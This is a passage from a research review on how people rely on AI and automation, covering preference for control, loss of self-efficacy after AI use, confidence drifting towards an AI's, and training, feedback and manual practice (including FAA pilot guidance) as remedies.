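The preference also appears when people can choose how much an AI does. In the negotiation experiment reported in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people preferred an AI that advised them to one that negotiated for them, although the negotiating AI brought greater economic gains. One participant who preferred the adviser explained, "I still have full control". *Choose Your Agent* calls the lost gains a "control premium", but this interpretation was made after the fact, and later studies would need to measure the wish for control directly. Other participants gave a different reason,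 saying that they did not trust AI bots.

The 287 participants in *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) preferred AI teammates that deferred to them and left them a meaningful part in the work. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, people often wanted an AI to do most of a task while they kept oversight or the final say. Many people who refuse to let a tool make a decision may therefore accept a version that leaves the decision to them.

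### Experiments that find little aversion

In other experiments, people liked algorithms at least as much as human advisers. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported six experiments in which people without special expertise followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. These participants still gave too little weight to advice in general. In experiments with 5,639 people, Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, found that participants were more willing to delegate a moral decision to an AI than to another person.

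These results conflict with the idea that people generally dislike machines, but they are consistent with people wanting to decide for themselves. People who take advice still make the decision. When people choose which of two delegates will decide for them, they give up the decision either way, so choosing the AI does not show that they were happy to delegate.

Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, proposes a way to distinguish a low opinion of algorithms from a dislike of them. In this model, a person judging a piece of work combines what they expected with what they can see of its quality:

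expected quality = w × evidence + (1 − w) × prior belief

People accept the work if its expected quality exceeds a threshold, and they set a higher threshold for sources they dislike. The weight w grows as the evidence becomes clearer.

Suppose someone expects a score of 60 from humans and 50 from AI, and sees work that looks worth 70. If they give the evidence a weight (w) of 0.5 and their expectation the rest, they rate the work at 65 when it comes from a human and 60 when it comes from an AI. If the evidence is clearer and w is 0.9, the ratings are 69 and 68, so the bias from low expectations almost disappears. But if the person dislikes AI and demands 5 points more from it, that gap remains however clear the evidence is.

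Antoniou tested the model by asking people to judge answers to five economic questions, some factual and some more open to interpretation. Participants learned that either human economists or AI chatbots had written the answers. They did not systematically favour the humans, so there was no aversion to AI for the model to explain. Because participants judged answers rather than making decisions of their own, the experiment does not test whether people refuse AI to stay in control.

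*Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) reports three experiments in which a total of 841 people compared human and algorithmic decision-makers for financial and romantic choices. The options differed in how much control they left to the participant and how good the results would be. Participants showed little sign of rejecting algorithms by default. Both more control and better results made an option more attractive, and their relative importance depended on whether the choice was financial or romantic.

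## Does using automation change people's confidence in themselves?

People who let an AI do a whole task tend to feel less able to do it alone afterwards, at least in the short term, while those who use it to develop their own ideas mostly do not. Users also overestimate how well they and the AI do together. In the most detailed experiment, this seems to have come mainly from overrating the AI, though it can look like growing confidence in their own ability.

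### How reliance could increase itself

Confidence affects reliance, so if reliance also affects confidence, a small change in either could grow:

1. A person starts relying on a machine more, perhaps because they are busy or because it has improved.
2. They do the task by hand less often.
3. Their skill declines, or they have fewer successes to remind them that they have it.
4. They feel less able to do the task alone.
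5. They rely on the machine even more, and practise even less.

People may lose confidence in a skill within minutes if they compare their own work with the machine's and feel they cannot match it, though losing the skill itself usually takes weeks or months. Bandura considered people's own successes the most dependable source of self-efficacy, and someone who hands the whole task to a machine gets no such successes from it.

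Even if every step happens, reliance need not grow without limit. Suppose that each extra percentage point of reliance lowers confidence by c points on a ten-point scale, and that each lost point of confidence raises reliance by r percentage points. Going round the loop once multiplies an increase in reliance by g = c × r. If g is less than 1, the increases get smaller each time and add up to:

total increase = initial increase / (1 − g)

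If c is 0.05 and r is 10, then g is 0.5, and an initial increase in reliance of 10 percentage points grows to 20. If c is 0.02 and r is still 10, then g is 0.2, and the same increase grows to 12.5. Reliance keeps growing until the person uses the machine for everything only if g is 1 or more.

People might credit themselves with the machine's work. A student who gets a high mark for an essay that an AI rewrote might conclude that they write well. Bandura expected people who have had a lot of help to attribute their success to that help, but writers may find it hard to tell an AI's contribution from their own.

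If reliance raises people's confidence in working alone, c is negative and the loop corrects itself. With g at −0.5, the initial increase of 10 points shrinks to about 6.7 because the person takes back some of the work. If they now overestimate their ability, they will rely on the automation too little. Greater confidence in using the tool has the opposite effect, since someone who thinks they get excellent results with an AI has good reason to keep using it.

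### Operators who stop practising

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains why people who supervise automation may be unable to take over from it. Experienced operators can adjust an industrial process with few actions and bring the output smoothly to its new level, while inexperienced operators make it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may control the process like a beginner.

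Knowledge of the process fades too, because people find it harder to recall what they seldom use. Operators also learn how a plant responds mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens. Yet they usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge noted a concern that later generations of operators would not have the chance to learn their skills through manual control, as the operators of the time had.

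Skill also affects how operators feel about the job, because they know they can take over if they have to. Without it, Bainbridge wrote, the job is "very boring but very responsible". At one automated plant, operators on the night shift would switch the process to manual unless managers were present. If they did this to keep their skills, people may resist losing skills to automation when they get the chance, though a single anecdote cannot show how often.

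Bainbridge did not measure confidence, and people can lose skill without losing confidence. Operators who never take over from the automation have no failures to learn from, so they may still believe they are as skilled as before. The loop would then stop at the fourth step, but the operators would be overconfident in an emergency.

Something similar can happen to students. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with 994 students. Compared with a control group, those who practised with a tutor based on GPT-4 did 48% better during practice but 17% worse in later tests without AI. A version with features to protect learning raised practice performance by 127% and reduced the later harm. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites a finding that students who practised with unrestricted access to a language model did not notice that they performed worse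 in an exam without it. Unlike Bainbridge's operators, these students were still learning, so they may have failed to gain a skill rather than lost one.

### Writing an essay with a language model

In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) tracked people's confidence while they worked with an AI. The participants were 302 native English speakers who had recently used language models. They had up to 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words and could ask GPT-4.1 for any kind of help. Between prompts, they rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that they could complete the essay on their own and how much they trusted the model to support them.

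On average, self-efficacy fell by 0.115 points per turn and trust rose by 0.111. Participants took an average of 4.67 turns, so self-efficacy typically fell by about half a point in total. Most people's ratings did not change much, however. Park and colleagues grouped participants by how their ratings changed from those they gave before the task, counting only changes of at least two points.

| Pattern | What happened to the rating | Self-efficacy | Trust |
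|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | No change of two points or more | 171 people (56.6%) | 231 people (76.5%) |
| Decrease | Ended at least two points lower | 83 (27.5%) | 3 (1.0%) |
| Recovery | Fell at least two points, then returned | 33 (10.9%) | 16 (5.3%) |
| Increase | Ended at least two points higher | 12 (4.0%) | 47 (15.6%) |
| Reversion | Rose at least two points, then returned | 3 (1.0%) | 5 (1.7%) |

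Falls in self-efficacy greatly outnumbered rises, but the scale left more room for falls. The three largest groups started with an average self-efficacy of about 6, and nobody who starts at 6 or 7 can rise by two points. The first rating was also about academic writing in general, while later ones were about this essay, so some people may have found the essay harder than they expected. Everyone wrote with the model, so the experiment cannot show how much confidence people would have lost by writing the essay alone.

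People whose self-efficacy fell used a larger share of their requests to ask for direct edits than people whose self-efficacy stayed stable. They also more often asked for a draft and then for edits to it, or for one edit after another. Their essays ended up closer to the model's text, and they felt less like they had written the essays themselves. People whose self-efficacy recovered asked for feedback on their writing more often than those whose self-efficacy fell and stayed down.

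These links are correlational. Watching a model rewrite their sentences might lower people's confidence, or people who are losing confidence might ask for rewriting. A difficult topic might also lead writers to lose confidence and ask for rewriting. The groups had similar self-efficacy at the start, so the difference probably arose during the task, but it is unclear whether confidence fell before or after people asked for rewriting.

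Park and colleagues suggest that people lost confidence by comparing themselves with a model that produced polished text almost instantly. Although trust in the model rose on average as self-efficacy fell, people who trusted it more lost confidence more slowly, which is the opposite of what one might expect from this explanation. The researchers' statistical model predicts a fall of 0.115 points per turn for someone with average trust, but only 0.077 for someone whose trust is one point higher.

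### Copying compared with collaborating

An experiment gives better evidence that the way people use AI affects their confidence. *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* (Tkacik, 2026) describes the research, which Yidan Yin of Penn State University and three colleagues published in *Scientific Reports*. About 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management did two writing tasks like those in their jobs. For the first task, some wrote by hand, some worked with an AI on their own ideas, and some copied and pasted an AI's answer, as the researchers had assigned them. Everyone did the second task without AI.

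After the first task, people who had copied rated their manual self-efficacy nearly 10% lower than those who had written by hand. They also found the work nearly 10% less meaningful and felt nearly 20% less ownership of it. Those who had collaborated with the AI did not differ meaningfully from those who had written by hand.

Copying the first text raised enjoyment and satisfaction with the result by up to 29% compared with writing by hand. But when the same people had to write the second text themselves, their satisfaction was 21% lower than among people who had written both texts by hand. Their self-efficacy and sense of meaning also remained lower.

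Yin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that returning to manual work does not easily undo the harm. One short task is a weak test of that, since the whole experiment took only 20 to 30 minutes. People who had written by hand the first time also had more practice by the second task. Because the percentages compare groups, part of the gap may have arisen because manual writing raised confidence, rather than because copying lowered it. Either way, people who did the work themselves ended up more confident than people who did not, as Bandura's theory predicts.

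The experiment supports a link between one kind of reliance and lower self-efficacy, which is only part of the loop. It does not show that lower confidence led anyone to use AI more, because participants could not choose how to do either task. It also does not test whether people lose skill, which would take longer than half an hour.

### Evidence from months of use

Wen, Lei and Liu (2025), in *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects of AI*, surveyed 1,108 employees three times over a year. Those who scored higher on AI dependence at the start had lower work self-efficacy six months later (standardised coefficient −0.38). The analysis accounted for how intensively people used AI, so heavy use alone does not explain the result.

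But the researchers measured self-efficacy only once. Employees who already doubted themselves might have become dependent on AI for that reason, which would give the same result. The dependence scale, which the researchers adapted from one for smartphone addiction, also measures distress. It includes statements such as "I feel anxious and upset when I cannot use artificial intelligence". Someone can rely on AI for most of their work without agreeing with that statement, and an anxious person might agree with it and also rate their own ability low.

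The Star's *Office workers who rely on AI jeopardise self-belief and originality* (2026) reports similar findings from a survey of 1,923 adults in Canada and the United States. Six in ten said AI "did most of the thinking", and participants reported less confidence in their own independent reasoning. According to Asianet Newsable, those who questioned, adjusted or rejected the AI's suggestions felt more confident. This is also only a correlation, and people who are already confident may be more willing to question an AI.

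*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete description of the loop. The study used three surveys and four focus groups to follow 43 software engineering students who built web applications in teams over a semester. Some let AI make design decisions and then write code that they could no longer evaluate. They got stuck in their own programs, which they did not understand, so they relied on AI even more. They also described shame, frustration and a loss of connection with their work.

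These students may have judged their abilities accurately. If they could not understand the code, they were right to doubt that they could fix it without AI. Relying on AI had made them need it more, and a more accurate view of their abilities would not have changed that.

Other students kept or regained control. They learned more about the technologies involved, had the AI work in small steps they could test, edited its plans before it wrote any code, and asked it to explain the code afterward. Relaxed deadlines and teaching on how to work with AI seem to have helped. Cassee and colleagues found the problem only in students' own words, because the surveys' fixed questions missed it. Such accounts show how a loop can develop, but not how common it is or how the same students would have fared without AI.

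### Do people credit themselves with the AI's work?

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 Americans 20 logic problems from a law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, at least once on each problem. Before and after the test, participants estimated how many problems they would get right with ChatGPT and without it, and how many ChatGPT would get right alone.

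| Number right out of 20 | Estimate before | Estimate after | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant with ChatGPT | 15.96 | 16.50 | 12.98 |
| ChatGPT alone | 16.54 | 17.74 | 13.65 |
| Participant without AI | 11.64 | 11.61 | 9.45 (from an earlier study of 3,543 people) |

Participants overestimated their score with ChatGPT by about 3.5 points. Most of this overestimate was there before they started, when they already expected to get almost 16 right. They also overestimated ChatGPT's own score by about four points, which is enough to explain the error. (The answers about ChatGPT vary too much for a 20-question test, so a few impossible answers probably raised those averages slightly.)

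The participants' confidence in their own ability hardly changed. Before the test, their average estimate of how many problems they would get right without AI was 11.64, and afterwards it was 11.61. On average, then, they didn't take credit for the AI's work or lose confidence in their own. If the earlier sample is a fair guide to their ability, they were already overconfident about working alone before the test.

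That stability may not extend to other tasks. Participants had to consult ChatGPT on every problem, so they learned little about how they would have done without it. Dolan (2025) adds in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* that most participants copied questions into the chat and accepted the answers without much checking. Their confidence was high whether an answer was right or wrong. Those with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident but judged their scores less accurately.

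Fernandes and colleagues then ran a second study with 452 people, some working with AI and some without, and offered them a bonus for estimating their scores correctly. Dolan reports that the people with AI again scored higher and again overestimated their scores, so a lack of effort does not explain the error.

Without AI, the weakest performers overestimated themselves most, but people with AI overestimated themselves by similar amounts whatever their score. In the first study, this conclusion depends on a statistical model, because the raw averages still show the lowest scorers overestimating themselves by about 4.5 points and the highest by 1.7. AI users' scores were also close together, as one would expect when people accept answers from the same system.

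*Beyond the Steeper Curve* proposes an explanation for results like these: AI improves what people produce much more than what they understand, and because people judge themselves by what they produce, their self-assessments become less accurate. This fits people's estimates of their scores with ChatGPT, but not their estimates of how they would do alone, which stayed the same after they had used it. Christopher Koch, the author, bases this explanation on earlier research and notes that little of that research tests it directly.

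The size of the overestimate also depends on the AI. GPT-4o got about 14 of the 20 problems right, and newer models are much better. People who assume that an AI will get 17 or 18 right may now be correct, or may underestimate it, without having become better at judging themselves.

### Confidence that follows the AI's

People can become more confident in their own answers without becoming more skilled. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li and colleagues had 270 people predict whether others earned more than $50,000 a year, based on details such as age and occupation. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone, and rated their confidence in each. In the middle round, they gave their own prediction and confidence before seeing the AI's. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its confidence also averaged about 80%.

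People's average confidence moved about 0.4 standard deviations closer to the AI's in the second round and remained closer to it in the third, when the AI was gone. Their accuracy did not change. It made no significant difference whether the AI advised them, worked as an equal partner or made the decisions while they watched.

As their confidence moved towards the AI's, most people became more confident, which made them worse at judging their own accuracy because they were right only 64% of the time. In the second round, 201 of the 270 people were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to its confidence would have made them more overconfident. The same move would have helped only the 25 who were overconfident and more confident than the AI. In the first round, more accurate people were slightly more confident (a correlation of .17), but by the third round this link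 had almost disappeared (.03).

When people learned after each prediction whether they had been right, their confidence followed the AI's less closely. In the third round, their confidence was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than it had been at the start.

Li and colleagues attribute the change to imitation, but agreement could also explain much of it. Among people whom the AI advised, 69% of first answers matched the AI's and did not change. People who repeatedly hear that a fairly confident partner agrees with them have some reason to feel surer. All participants saw the same AI, and nobody did all three rounds without one. Randomly assigning people to AIs with different levels of confidence would be a stronger test.

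When the AI acted as an adviser, people whose confidence poorly matched their accuracy were more likely to reject correct advice (a correlation of .34), and their final answers were less accurate (a correlation of −.22). An AI that makes people more sure of themselves may therefore lead them to use it too little.

### Working alone and working with the tool

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once one looks at what people were judging and when.

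| Study | What people judged | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Ability to finish the essay alone | While using the AI | Fell on average, but stable for most |
| Tkacik | Ability to do the task without AI | After copying, and again after writing by hand | Lower than among people who had not used AI |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Score without AI | Before and after using it | No change |
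| Fernandes and colleagues | Score with AI | After using it | Too high by 3.5 points |
| *As Confidence Aligns* | Accuracy of their own predictions | Before, during and after using AI | Moved towards the AI's confidence, mostly upwards |

People in Fernandes's experiment overestimated how well they did with an AI, while people in the writing experiments became less confident in what they could do alone. Both can happen to the same person. A manager who has an AI write all their reports may feel sure that the reports are good but doubt that they could still write one without help.

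Some questionnaires do not separate people's confidence in their own ability from their confidence in working with AI. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (Hossain, 2026) surveyed 382 undergraduates. Only 4.5% were "dependent" users, who let AI take over the thinking. The 34.3% who used AI most selectively and critically scored lowest on every outcome measure. Hossain argues that this is because the measures used statements of the form "I use generative AI tools to achieve X". Students who do most of the work themselves will tend to disagree with these, however well they write, so high scores among heavier users do not show that AI made them more confident as writers.

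A small pilot study illustrates the same problem. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-efficacy*, had 13 Korean students write two essays each, with different kinds of help from ChatGPT. After each essay, students rated statements about it, such as whether they had used evidence effectively. Those with AI help throughout averaged 82 out of 100, and those with none averaged 62. But the students with AI help were rating essays that ChatGPT had helped to write, and the group without help had only two students.

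The kind of help may also affect confidence. All five students who used AI only to improve their sentences lost confidence between the first essay and the second, by an average of 5.7 points. The two who used it only for ideas gained an average of 11.1 points, though one of them accounted for most of that gain. With so few people, chance could explain all of this, but the pattern resembles the results of the larger studies, in which people who asked for edits or copied an answer had lower self-efficacy than those who did more of the writing themselves.

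The two writing experiments and the income experiment all concern people's confidence in their own work, but their results still differ. In the income task, people made every prediction themselves before seeing the AI's, and the two usually matched. Someone who copies an AI's text has written nothing that the AI's text could confirm, and someone who asks it to edit a draft sees their words replaced with better ones. An AI may therefore raise people's confidence when its output matches their work and lower it when its output replaces their work, although no experiment has compared the two directly.

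People tend to rely on a tool more when they are less confident working alone or more confident working with it. Suppose an employee starts using an AI and rates their confidence at 7 out of 10 both with and without it. A year later, they rate it at 9 with the AI and 5 without. Their average confidence hasn't changed, so a survey that measured only their overall confidence at work might find no effect. But they began with no reason to prefer either way of working, and now have a strong reason to use the AI every time. If the AI then becomes unavailable, they may struggle, like one student in the pilot study who normally wrote with AI and found it very hard to write without it.

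## Can training and feedback bring reliance into line with ability?

Feedback can bring people's confidence closer to their accuracy and help them make better use of a good system. No experiment has clearly shown that the change in confidence causes the better use. Training can make people more confident with technology, but researchers have seldom checked whether trainees then rely on it wisely.

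The aim is for people to judge their own ability accurately, which can mean becoming either less confident or more. Encouraging everyone would help only those who underrate their ability, and warning everyone about overconfidence only those who overrate it.

| Problem | Likely error | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident in doing the task | Rejects good advice | Practice with the right answers and a comparison of confidence with accuracy |
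| Underconfident in doing the task | Accepts bad advice | The same feedback, though few studies test underconfident people separately |
| Anxious about the technology | Avoids the tool | Training in which people succeed at real tasks |
| Out of practice | Cannot take over from the machine | Regular manual work, which regulators recommend but have not tested as a way to correct confidence |

People with either of the last two problems may be right to doubt themselves. They need more skill, and encouragement without practice would make their beliefs about their own ability less accurate.

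### Correcting confidence before people see advice

*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reports the main test of correcting self-confidence, a series of three studies. Participants read short profiles of Americans and predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. When an AI helped, it was right in 15 of 20 cases, and its stated confidence indicated its accuracy fairly well.

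The researchers measured calibration by grouping each person's predictions by how confident they were:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of predictions in the group × gap between accuracy and average confidence)

For example, someone might make half their predictions with 60% confidence and get 60% right, and the other half with 90% confidence and get 70% right. The gaps are 0 and 20 points, so the calibration error is 10 points.

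In the first study, 94 people made a prediction, rated their confidence, saw the AI's prediction and gave a final answer. Those with a larger calibration error showed more under-reliance (a correlation of .40) and more over-reliance (.34). But Ma and colleagues counted every wrong final answer as under-reliance if the AI was right and as over-reliance if the AI was wrong, regardless of the person's first prediction. People who are bad at the task will score higher on both measures even if they ignore the AI, and they may also be badly calibrated. Ability could therefore explain some of both correlations.

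The second study left out the AI and compared three ways of improving calibration among 241 people, some of whom received no help:

- One group considered the opposite. Before rating their confidence, they listed details that favoured the other answer and the likeliest reason they might be wrong.
- Another group could bet up to ten coins on each prediction, from a stake of 200 coins worth $1.
- A third group made 20 extra predictions with feedback. After each one, they learned the right answer and whether they had been overconfident or underconfident. They then saw a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy.

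Considering the opposite, betting and receiving feedback all helped people predict incomes more accurately than people who had no help, but betting did not improve calibration. People found considering the opposite mentally demanding, so the final study used feedback. Those who had no help were the worst calibrated, yet they rated their confidence as more appropriate than the two groups with improved calibration did. Asking people whether they are overconfident is therefore a poor way to find out who needs help.

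In the third study, 57 people had the feedback session before working with the AI and 60 did not.

| Measure | Effect of the feedback session |
|---|---|
| Calibration error | Lower |
| Accuracy before seeing the AI's answer | Higher |
| Final accuracy | Higher |
| Under-reliance | Lower |
| Over-reliance | No significant difference |
| Accuracy when the person first disagreed with the AI | No significant difference |
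| Share of disagreements in which the person switched | No significant difference |

The fall in under-reliance does not show that people took more good advice. Someone who ignores the AI completely and is right 70% of the time has an under-reliance score of about 30%. If practice raises their accuracy to 78%, the feedback group's average before seeing the AI's answers, the score falls to about 22%, although they still take no advice. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a person's own accuracy affects this measure. Accuracy after a disagreement is a stricter test, and it did not improve significantly.

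Reliance did change in one way. When people in the feedback group disagreed with the AI, they more often went with whichever of the two was more confident. This is sensible if both are well calibrated. It reduced errors when the AI was confident and right or unsure and wrong, but increased them when the AI was confident and wrong or unsure and right. Each person saw only five wrong AI answers, so the study could easily have missed an effect on over-reliance.

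The feedback group also had 20 more practice cases with answers than the other group, so they may have become more accurate simply by getting better at predicting incomes. A third group that learned the right answers but nothing about their own calibration would have separated the effect of practice from that of calibration feedback. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites this research as showing that better calibrated confidence leads to more rational reliance and better results, but the extra practice could also explain the rise in accuracy.

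Correcting people's estimates of their overall score has had less success. In a study by He and colleagues, people who had underestimated themselves did worse after a logic tutorial, though chance could explain much of the decline.

### Pushing confidence up or down

*The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) proposed moving people's confidence to the level that would produce the best decision. In the study, 121 people read summaries of companies' calls with investors and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall. They then saw an AI's prediction and could change their own. The researchers compared how often people switched to an AI prediction that differed from theirs when their confidence was above the median and when it was below.

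| AI's prediction | Taken when less confident | Taken when more confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 41.2% | 27.9% |
| Wrong | 43.2% | 20.9% |

Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that shaping confidence could improve the performance of people working with AI by nearly 50%. In their experiment, people took right advice 48% more often when less confident, and wrong advice 52% less often when more confident. The 50% figure reflects these relative differences, not a gain in accuracy, and the experiment did not set anyone's confidence to a chosen level. To get both benefits, a system would have to lower people's confidence only when the AI was right and raise it only when the AI was wrong, but a system that could tell these cases apart could give the right answer itself.

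The researchers wrote positive, neutral and negative versions of each summary with the same facts, and people were more confident after reading a positive or negative version than a neutral one. Participants saw the versions at random, so the wording probably caused the difference. But the experiment did not show that changing the wording improves reliance, and slanting a financial summary to steer readers' confidence could mislead them about the company.

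A more promising approach is to show people an example of cautious judgement. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells were blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They practised on 100 images with the right answers and another 100 with an AI's predictions, then took a test without either. The AI was correct about 94% of the time. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw probabilities corrected to match its accuracy, and a third saw only its answers.

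At the start, participants were right about 70% of the time, but almost half of their answers were either 10% or lower, or 90% or higher. Only those who saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their calibration error, measured here with squared gaps, fell from .063 to .041. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points in all three groups.

The cautious AI taught people to be less sure in general, but not which cells deserved more doubt. *As Confidence Aligns* describes a similar drift towards an AI's confidence, though here the drift was in a useful direction. The same display might harm people who are already too cautious. Because it understates how good the AI is, it could also lead people to rely on the AI too little, but the experiment did not measure reliance. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* recommends keeping the AI's accurate probabilities available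 and openly labelling any version altered for teaching.

According to the same paper, earlier research found that learning the right answer after each judgement does not improve calibration. In the sessions that worked for Ma and colleagues, people also learned whether their confidence had been too high or too low.

### Feedback while using a machine

Wiczorek and Meyer tested whether feedback would help 80 students make better use of an alarm. The students looked at bars of different lengths, which represented products, and decided whether to reject each one as faulty. After practising with feedback, they made 200 decisions with an alarm that was right either 90% or 70% of the time. Half of them kept receiving feedback on whether each decision was right.

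The study reports sensitivity, a measure of how well someone distinguishes faulty products from good ones. Assuming that people made both kinds of error equally often, the scores convert to these percentages of correct decisions:

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| With the 90% alarm | 84% | 89% |
| With the 70% alarm | 79% | 79% |

Students working alone were correct about 81% of the time. Feedback therefore helped students gain most of the benefit of the better alarm, but it did not stop the worse alarm from lowering their accuracy. Feedback made students follow either alarm more, although those with the worse one should have learned to ignore it.

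Confidence was also higher with feedback. On a five-point scale, students with the better alarm averaged 4.0 with feedback and 3.2 without it, while those with the worse alarm averaged 3.3 and 3.0. Students were rating their confidence in decisions made with the alarm's help, so the ratings do not show that they felt more able to do the task alone. According to the abstract, feedback also increased trust, but the analysis found no significant effect on it.

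Wiczorek and Meyer found no good evidence that feedback worked by reducing overconfidence or increasing trust. They suggest that people treat an alarm as a teammate, so they take some of its advice even when the alarm is poor and insist on contributing even when it performs better than they do. If so, telling people clearly who is responsible for which decisions might help more than correcting their confidence, though the experiment did not test this.

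*The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* reports a test of feedback with an automated aid whose reliability changed. Eighty people decided whether each of 300 images had more orange or blue pixels, with a recommendation from the aid, and learned the right answer after each decision. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other, changing by ten percentage points every 50 images. Participants rated their trust and self-confidence every ten images.

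Neither trust nor self-confidence followed the changes in the aid's reliability. People who had started with the reliable aid trusted it more throughout, even when it had become no better than chance, and self-confidence stayed about the same in both groups. Accuracy did rise and fall with the aid's reliability, which suggests that people kept following its advice. This link was stronger in the group whose aid got worse.

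The researchers see this as a sign of complacency, but they did not measure reliance directly. People who use an aid sensibly will also do worse when it becomes less reliable, unless they can do just as well without it. Everyone received feedback, so the experiment cannot show what effect feedback had. Rittenberg and colleagues, who gave no feedback, had seen trust fall even while an aid was improving. Feedback may have kept trust steadier, but trust was still inaccurate.

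Feedback increased reliance in the alarm experiment without clearly changing people's confidence in their own ability. In the pixel experiment, 300 rounds of feedback did not change people's confidence, and the feedback's effect on reliance is unknown.

### Teaching people about the machine

Some training tries to correct people's opinion of the machine rather than of themselves. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly gave 36 Estonian school students either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also covered its limitations and how to use it well. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong.

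Students who had read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 56% in the other group, but this difference could be due to chance. They also rejected 37% of the right suggestions, compared with 19%. The warning seems to have made them more suspicious without helping them spot the wrong answers. The sample was small, and Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce over-reliance.

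Practice in checking answers may work better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 French students aged 13 to 15, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. The workshop explained how language models fail, and students practised predicting whether a prompt would work, judging the answer and revising the prompt. Two days later, all the students solved science problems with a chatbot and suggested prompts, some of which were too vague.

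Students who had attended the workshop accepted 52% of the vague prompts, while the other students accepted 67%. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and scored slightly higher on the problems. However, whole classes attended or missed the workshop depending on their timetables, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 students attended the workshop but missed the test. Clerc and colleagues did not measure whether the students had become better at judging their own ability.

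People can also learn about a machine by using it. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants became better at judging how often an AI was right at each level of confidence, even when its confidence was systematically misleading. Such learning could complement the feedback session that Ma and colleagues used, which made people follow a confident AI even when it was wrong.

### Training for people who doubt their technical skills

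Bandura's theory implies that people who doubt they can use a tool should start with tasks they can complete, because their own successes raise self-efficacy most. *Understanding Older People's Readiness for Receiving Telehealth* recommends this approach for older people learning to use remote healthcare. During the research, several participants completed a technical task they had expected to fail at.

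In the 1990s, Compeau and Higgins tested training based on social cognitive theory in *Application of Social Cognitive Theory to Training for Computer Skills*. They compared traditional lectures with behaviour modelling, in which people learn by watching someone demonstrate a skill. The results were mixed, and *The Role of Behavioral Modeling in Computer Skills Acquisition* notes that several expected relationships did not appear, especially those involving what people thought they would gain from using computers. *The Social Cognitive Model for Computer Training*, an attempt to repeat the experiment, proposed that the benefit of modelling depends on how complex the task is.

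More recent evidence comes mainly from older adults. *Effectiveness of Interventions for Addressing Digital Exclusion in Older Adults* (Wale, Everitt and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 studies and found signs that training can raise self-efficacy, reduce technophobia and increase the use of technology. Only three of the studies were randomised trials, and all 21 had weaknesses in their methods.

The largest of those trials followed 300 people aged 65 or over who were at risk of social isolation. Some received PRISM, a home computer system, and the others received a notebook with similar content. The PRISM group had higher computer self-efficacy after six months and after a year, though the estimated benefit was about a quarter smaller after a year. They also felt more comfortable with computers and were better at using them. In a smaller trial of one-to-one lessons, the share of people with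 little or no confidence in their digital skills fell from 52% to 35%, but with only 83 participants, this could have been due to chance.

Two other studies found gains in computer self-efficacy. *Effectiveness of Digital Health Literacy Interventions in Older Adults* combined results from several training programmes, but it compared people before and after training without a control group, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. In a pilot randomised trial, *The Mental Health Impact of Computer and Internet Training*, one-to-one lessons raised older people's computer self-efficacy but did not improve their attitudes to computers. This fits Bandura's distinction between self-efficacy and outcome expectations, since people can learn that they are able to use a tool but remain unconvinced that it is worth using.

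These studies offer little evidence that success itself caused the change, because many programmes combined practice with free equipment, personal attention or company. The studies also measured whether people used technology more, not whether they used it when it would help, and someone who has just learned to use a chatbot may still need to learn when to doubt it.

### Manual practice for pilots

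People who supervise automation can lose manual skill without noticing. Regular practice can maintain the skill and show them how good they still are. Aviation has the most developed guidance on this.

The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), a safety alert from the American aviation regulator, lists six kinds of manual flying that the agency had added to airlines' required training, including slow flight, flying without reliable airspeed readings, and recovering from stalls and bounced landings. The FAA also advises airlines to permit and encourage pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights, at least occasionally for a whole departure or arrival. It recommends that the captain decide when this is appropriate, based on the weather, traffic and the crew's experience. It advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

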